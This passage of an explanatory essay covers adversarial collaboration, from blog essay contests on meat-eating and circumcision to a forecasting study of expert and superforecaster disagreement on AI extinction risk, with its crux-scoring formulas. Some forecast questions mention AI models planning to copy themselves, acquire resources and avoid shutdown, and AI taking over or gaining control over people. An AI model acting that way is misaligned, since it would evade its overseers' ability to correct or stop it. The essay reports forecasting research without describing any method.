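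He thought the calorie essay succeeded because it dealt with a factual question where people really disagreed about the research, and that other teams did worse the further they moved from this model. The circumcision team found small medical benefits and no clear harms. But most arguments about circumcision are not about the size of those benefits and harms, and one reader threatened to boycott the blog for publishing the essay at all. The abortion team, BlockOfNihilism and Icerun (2019), agreed on the American data on abortion and pregnancy before turning to ethics, but they could not determine from the data when in fetal development abortion becomes wrong.

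Eight essays are too few to establish a rule, and a factual subject did not guarantee success. The essay on gene editing explained the technology at length but hardly addressed whether people should use it. Even on factual questions, opponents may check only the claims they disagree about. Readers of the calorie essay objected to its speculation that most people with a body mass index below 25 are malnourished, since that range includes everyone of healthy weight. Mark W admitted that he had argued too weakly that herd immunity matters because his partner never challenged it.

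The essay on meat was the exception to Alexander's diagnosis, because it took on a moral question and still did well. In *Is Eating Meat A Net Harm?* (2019), David G and Froolow asked whether factory-farmed animals have lives worth living, because the alternative for these animals is never to exist. For each species they estimated the probability that it is conscious, how much its suffering matters compared with a human's, and how good or bad its life is. They gave chickens a 75% chance of being conscious and treated one day in a broiler shed as equivalent to losing two days of human life. After adding health, cost and the environment, they estimated that a typical Western meat eater does about $9,500 of net harm a year, including about $3,200 to himself. Chickens accounted for $5,900. Cows came out slightly positive because David G and Froolow judged their lives worth living.

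The pair did not settle the moral question this way, but they showed how much each assumption affected the result. Readers could enter their own values in a spreadsheet. The main estimate leaned heavily toward the meat eater's assumptions and put the harm to others at about $6,300 a year. With the vegetarian's assumptions, the estimate was around $250,000.

### Changed minds and changed diets

David G and Froolow also rated their views before and after on a scale from −10 to 10, where negative numbers mean that eating meat is harmful. The vegetarian started at "a confident -5" and the meat eater at a "highly uncertain 2". They ended up agreeing on −3 and were very confident in it. The meat eater cut down on beef and chicken and ate more salmon, since they had concluded that fish are probably not conscious. The vegetarian was surprised by how marginal the case against eating meat looked on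 a typical person's assumptions, but expected to become more militant because even those assumptions implied harm.

This account is more specific than those most scientists gave in the survey by Isch and colleagues, but the pair worked out their starting positions afterward. The numbers also fit a simple compromise that requires no new evidence. If the confident view counts two and a half times as much as the uncertain one, the weighted average of −5 and 2 is exactly −3. The change in the meat eater's diet is better evidence that he was persuaded, at least for a while.

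Several readers said that they had changed their diets too. One had cut meat to about 20% of the previous amount, and others had given up chicken or switched to fish. One reader gave up pork, although the estimate counted the lives of farmed pigs as very slightly worth living. Alexander chose these comments from people who had voted or written on the blog, only weeks after the essay appeared. Nobody checked what the readers ate, or whether they kept it up. The comments also don't show that the collaboration caused these changes, since a good essay by a single author might have had the same effect.

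### Did one side argue poorly?

Some readers were not impressed by the pair's agreement and asked how anyone could tell whether the two had honestly converged or the meat eater had "slacked off". Alexander replied that the meat eater had posted a comment explaining what convinced him. A reader had raised the general problem in 2018, warning that an essay by two amateurs would tend to favor the better researcher, and Alexander had accepted that risk.

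That is a fair answer to the charge of laziness, and the main estimate supports it, since a partner who had given up is unlikely to have got his own assumptions into it. It does not answer the complaint that he was the wrong opponent. Commenters under the essay wanted someone with strong and considered reasons for eating meat, and the pair's own scale suggests they had a point, because a highly uncertain 2 is close to the middle. One commenter also noticed that the essay gave the figure implied by the vegetarian's unchecked assumptions but no equivalent for a committed meat eater. A sincere account of being persuaded shows that the arguments worked on this person, but he may have been unusually easy to persuade. Alexander conceded that in other essays one partner had represented his own reasons well but left out reasons that mattered to other people on his side.

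Alexander said that with unlimited money he would pay well-known intellectuals whom everyone trusted "to stick to their guns". Using such people would make an agreement more convincing to outsiders, but also less likely. Klein was such an adversary, and he and Kahneman agreed on when to trust experts, though both kept their basic attitudes. An amateur with weak views can change his mind more easily, but people on his side then have less reason to follow him.

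### Why the contests ended

Alexander did not plan a third contest. He had hoped others would copy the contests, but he wrote in a comment under *2019 Adversarial Collaboration Entries* that he saw nobody else taking up the idea. Formatting the essays was a lot of work, and he felt that two years had explored the idea well enough. Entries were also much harder to finish because each needed two people. In the second contest, 22 of the 30 teams dropped out, and he worried about the wasted effort. He replaced the contest with one for book reviews, which need only one author each.

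Experience did not guarantee that a team would finish. *Adversarial Collaboration Update* (2019) lists the first seven teams to register. Only two of them, on circumcision and meat eating, went on to submit an essay, and three of the other five included a prizewinner from 2018. Alexander did not report why each team gave up. Some people probably ran out of time or lost touch with their partners, but pairs who disagreed strongly may also have found it harder to write a joint conclusion. If so, the published essays make agreement look easier than it was, and the dropouts would have included some of the committed opponents readers wanted to hear from. The survey of scientists also missed people who had abandoned a project.

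## Can it narrow disagreement about AI risk?

Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100. Forecasters adapt adversarial collaboration by asking each adversary for a probability, then having them look together for cruxes, which are questions that will be resolved much sooner and could change their forecasts. Each adversary says in advance how either answer to a crux would change their forecast. Adversaries do much the same before an experiment under the 2001 protocol, but here they have to wait for events instead of collecting data.

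The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, tried this because of a puzzling result from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who worked on both projects, the participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion, even though the organizers rewarded persuasive arguments.

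Scott Alexander, who ran the essay contests, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had too many other questions to answer. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

### Eight weeks of argument

The researchers recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. For the other side, they wanted 11 people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. To find these people, they started with recommendations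 from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

Participants argued on a private forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. Most of these calls had a moderator. During the calls, the two summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and could question outside experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

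The skeptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs, but the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Much of this movement had little to do with the other side's arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who moved, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited the growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Another concerned participant went from 65% to 55%, partly because of the forum discussions, but was not much more hopeful. They now gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone, which the definition did not count. One skeptic rose from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking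 about a dangerous period in which AI systems have growing control over people but are not yet clearly superior.

### What is a crux worth?

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and hour-long forecasts on four, then scored each question with two measures.

The value of information is how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a crux. Let *u* be their current forecast of catastrophe and *c* the probability they give the crux. Their forecast will become *u₁* if the crux happens and *u₀* if it does not. Then:

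Value of information = *c* × KL(*u₁*, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × KL(*u₀*, *u*)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two forecasts are:

KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This is how much a forecaster can expect their score to improve by replacing *q* with *p*, if *p* is right. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

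Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might give a crux a 20% chance of happening. If the crux happens, their forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, their forecast rises to 29.7%. The KL terms for these outcomes are 0.0536 and 0.0025, so the crux's value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.244, so this crux provides about 5% of the maximum. At least half of the concerned group had a favorite crux roughly this good or better. The equivalent figure for the skeptics was 9.5%, but of a much smaller maximum, because they were already nearly certain.

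The probability-weighted average of the two possible forecasts in this example must equal the original 25%, because anyone who expects their forecast to fall on average should lower it now. One skeptic discovered the same rule during the study. They had said there was perhaps a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward, then realized that the forecast was probably too low and multiplied it by ten.

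### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

The second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer:

Value of discrimination = *D*(now) − [*c* × *D*(if the crux happens) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(if it does not)]

*D* is the disagreement between the two forecasters' predictions *a* and *b*, calculated as KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*). The forecasters usually give the crux different probabilities, so the researchers combined these into a single probability, *c*, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. A positive result means the forecasters should expect to converge, and a negative result means they should expect to move further apart.

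The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, this question was expected to narrow disagreement more than any other.

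Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the median pair, to whom they gave the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the METR finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Current forecast of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

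Their combined probability for the finding is 22.17%, which gives an expected reduction in disagreement of 5.35%. The researchers reduced the 22.7-point gap by this percentage to get 21.48 points. But they had measured the 5.35% in KL divergence, not percentage points. Averaging the two possible future gaps directly gives 21.7 points. Either way, Blake's estimate barely changes, and most of the expected narrowing comes from Yael becoming less worried if the tests find nothing.

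Even this small effect depends on the combined probability. The expected gap shrinks to 20.9 points with Blake's 15%, but stays at 22.7 with Yael's 31.5%. Yael's average future forecast, by her own probabilities, is the same as her current one, so she cannot expect to move toward Blake. In general, if two people with consistent forecasts give a crux the same probability, they cannot expect the answer to bring them closer together, whether they measure the gap in points or in KL divergence.

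A good shared crux is an event that people consider more or less likely, while agreeing on how it would affect the risk. The researchers imagined two people who put the risk of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it does not, but one gives such growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. Finding out whether the growth happens would remove nearly all of their disagreement. The real participants often disagreed about how an event would affect the risk as well as how likely it was.

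| Event by 2030 (median forecasts) | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Catastrophe forecast if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe forecast if it happens: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
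| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would learn nothing from the safety researchers changing theirs. The study's researchers think participants assumed that people whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only after seeing good evidence, and were not planning to follow the crowd.

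### Four possible sources of the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the groups had misunderstood each other. At the end, both groups could describe the opposing case well. For instance, concerned participants correctly reported the skeptics' view that killing every human is very hard. The researchers call this "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in their summary but "strong evidence" in their conclusion. The weaker wording fits better, because the researchers themselves judged the descriptions, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

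Hearing a range of views may not do much to make people revise a forecast. In an undergraduate thesis, *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare*, Chen (2023) analyzed data from 518 members of the public who forecast matters such as poverty and carbon dioxide levels. Those who then saw forecasts and reasons that resembled one another revised their own forecasts more often than those who saw a diverse set.

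The second possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. They did, but no single crux accounted for much of the gap. Probability theory also limits how much people can expect to change their minds, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. The researchers did not ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together, so a combination of cruxes might explain more.

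Differences in longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among skeptics and 88% in the concerned group). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic not until 2450. Skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely.

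The researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. On this question the medians were close, at 30% for skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. The skeptics spread the risk over centuries, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100.

This agreement comes partly from the longer period and partly from the broader definition. The medians for the same set of outcomes before 2100 were 7.6% and 35%, which differ by a factor of less than five, while the final medians for existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. So a large part of the dispute was about how bad the outcomes would be, as well as when they would happen. The survey found agreement that the original question had missed, but it doesn't show that anyone was persuaded.

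The last explanation was a difference in worldview. Skeptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and that long chains of events rarely happen as predicted. Concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive alongside something much smarter. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior first. This explanation fits what participants wrote, but the researchers did not design the study to test it and could not say where the difference came from.

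### Wording, recruitment and effort

Someone who feared AI takeover but expected survivors would have to give a low forecast of existential catastrophe. The researchers therefore also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The two sides' median forecasts were 1% and 32%, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

The wording of the cruxes is harder to defend. One skeptic pointed out that a model could have METR's three abilities "only barely" and pose little danger. Participants may have pictured different events when they read the same question, which could explain some of their apparent disagreement about what an event would mean. The forecasts were also unstable. When concerned participants forecast quickly, their median estimate was that two escalating AI disasters would raise the risk to 37%, but it was 17% when they spent about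 an hour on the question.

Both measures of a crux's value rely on people predicting their own reactions, and people may also be poor at this. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to barely change their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts substantially when politicians merely started paying attention.

The way participants were recruited limits what we can infer about other people from the small movement. The skeptics had already heard arguments for AI risk in the tournament and still gave forecasts below 1%, so the study may have selected people who were unusually hard to persuade. The essay contests had the opposite problem, with readers complaining that an adversary had given in too easily. The concerned participants came largely through the funder and its contacts, and do not represent AI experts in general. But Rosenberg and colleagues wanted capable advocates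 who disagreed strongly, and several of the concerned participants also had good forecasting records.

The difference in hours is only a limited problem. The researchers had asked for 3 to 10 hours a week, and both medians fall within that range. Skeptics had extra reading and chose to spend longer on their forecasts. If lack of effort had kept the groups apart, one might expect the skeptics, who worked more, to have changed their forecasts more, but they hardly changed them. Still, the concerned group had no comparable reading list of skeptical arguments, so the study was a better test of whether skeptics could be persuaded than of whether their opponents could. A comparison group that only followed the news that spring would have helped separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of GPT-4.

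### What has happened since

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

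Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture. The institute's summary of the scores, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, also reports almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk. This is a weak test of who is right about AI, because many of the questions were about other subjects, but neither side has grounds to claim that its record supports its forecast for 2100.

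Most of the cruxes from the 2023 study are due to resolve in 2030. One of them, like the Olympiad question, concerned mathematics. Participants forecast whether AI would by then solve an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, a Millennium Prize problem, or the Collatz conjecture. The skeptics put the chance at 20% and the concerned group put it at 10%. Neither group expected such a breakthrough to change its forecast of catastrophe much. The median skeptic's forecast would be 0.12% with the breakthrough and 0.10% without it, and the median concerned participant's would be 20% with it and about 24% without. Their actual reactions could be larger, as they were to the policy news of 2023.
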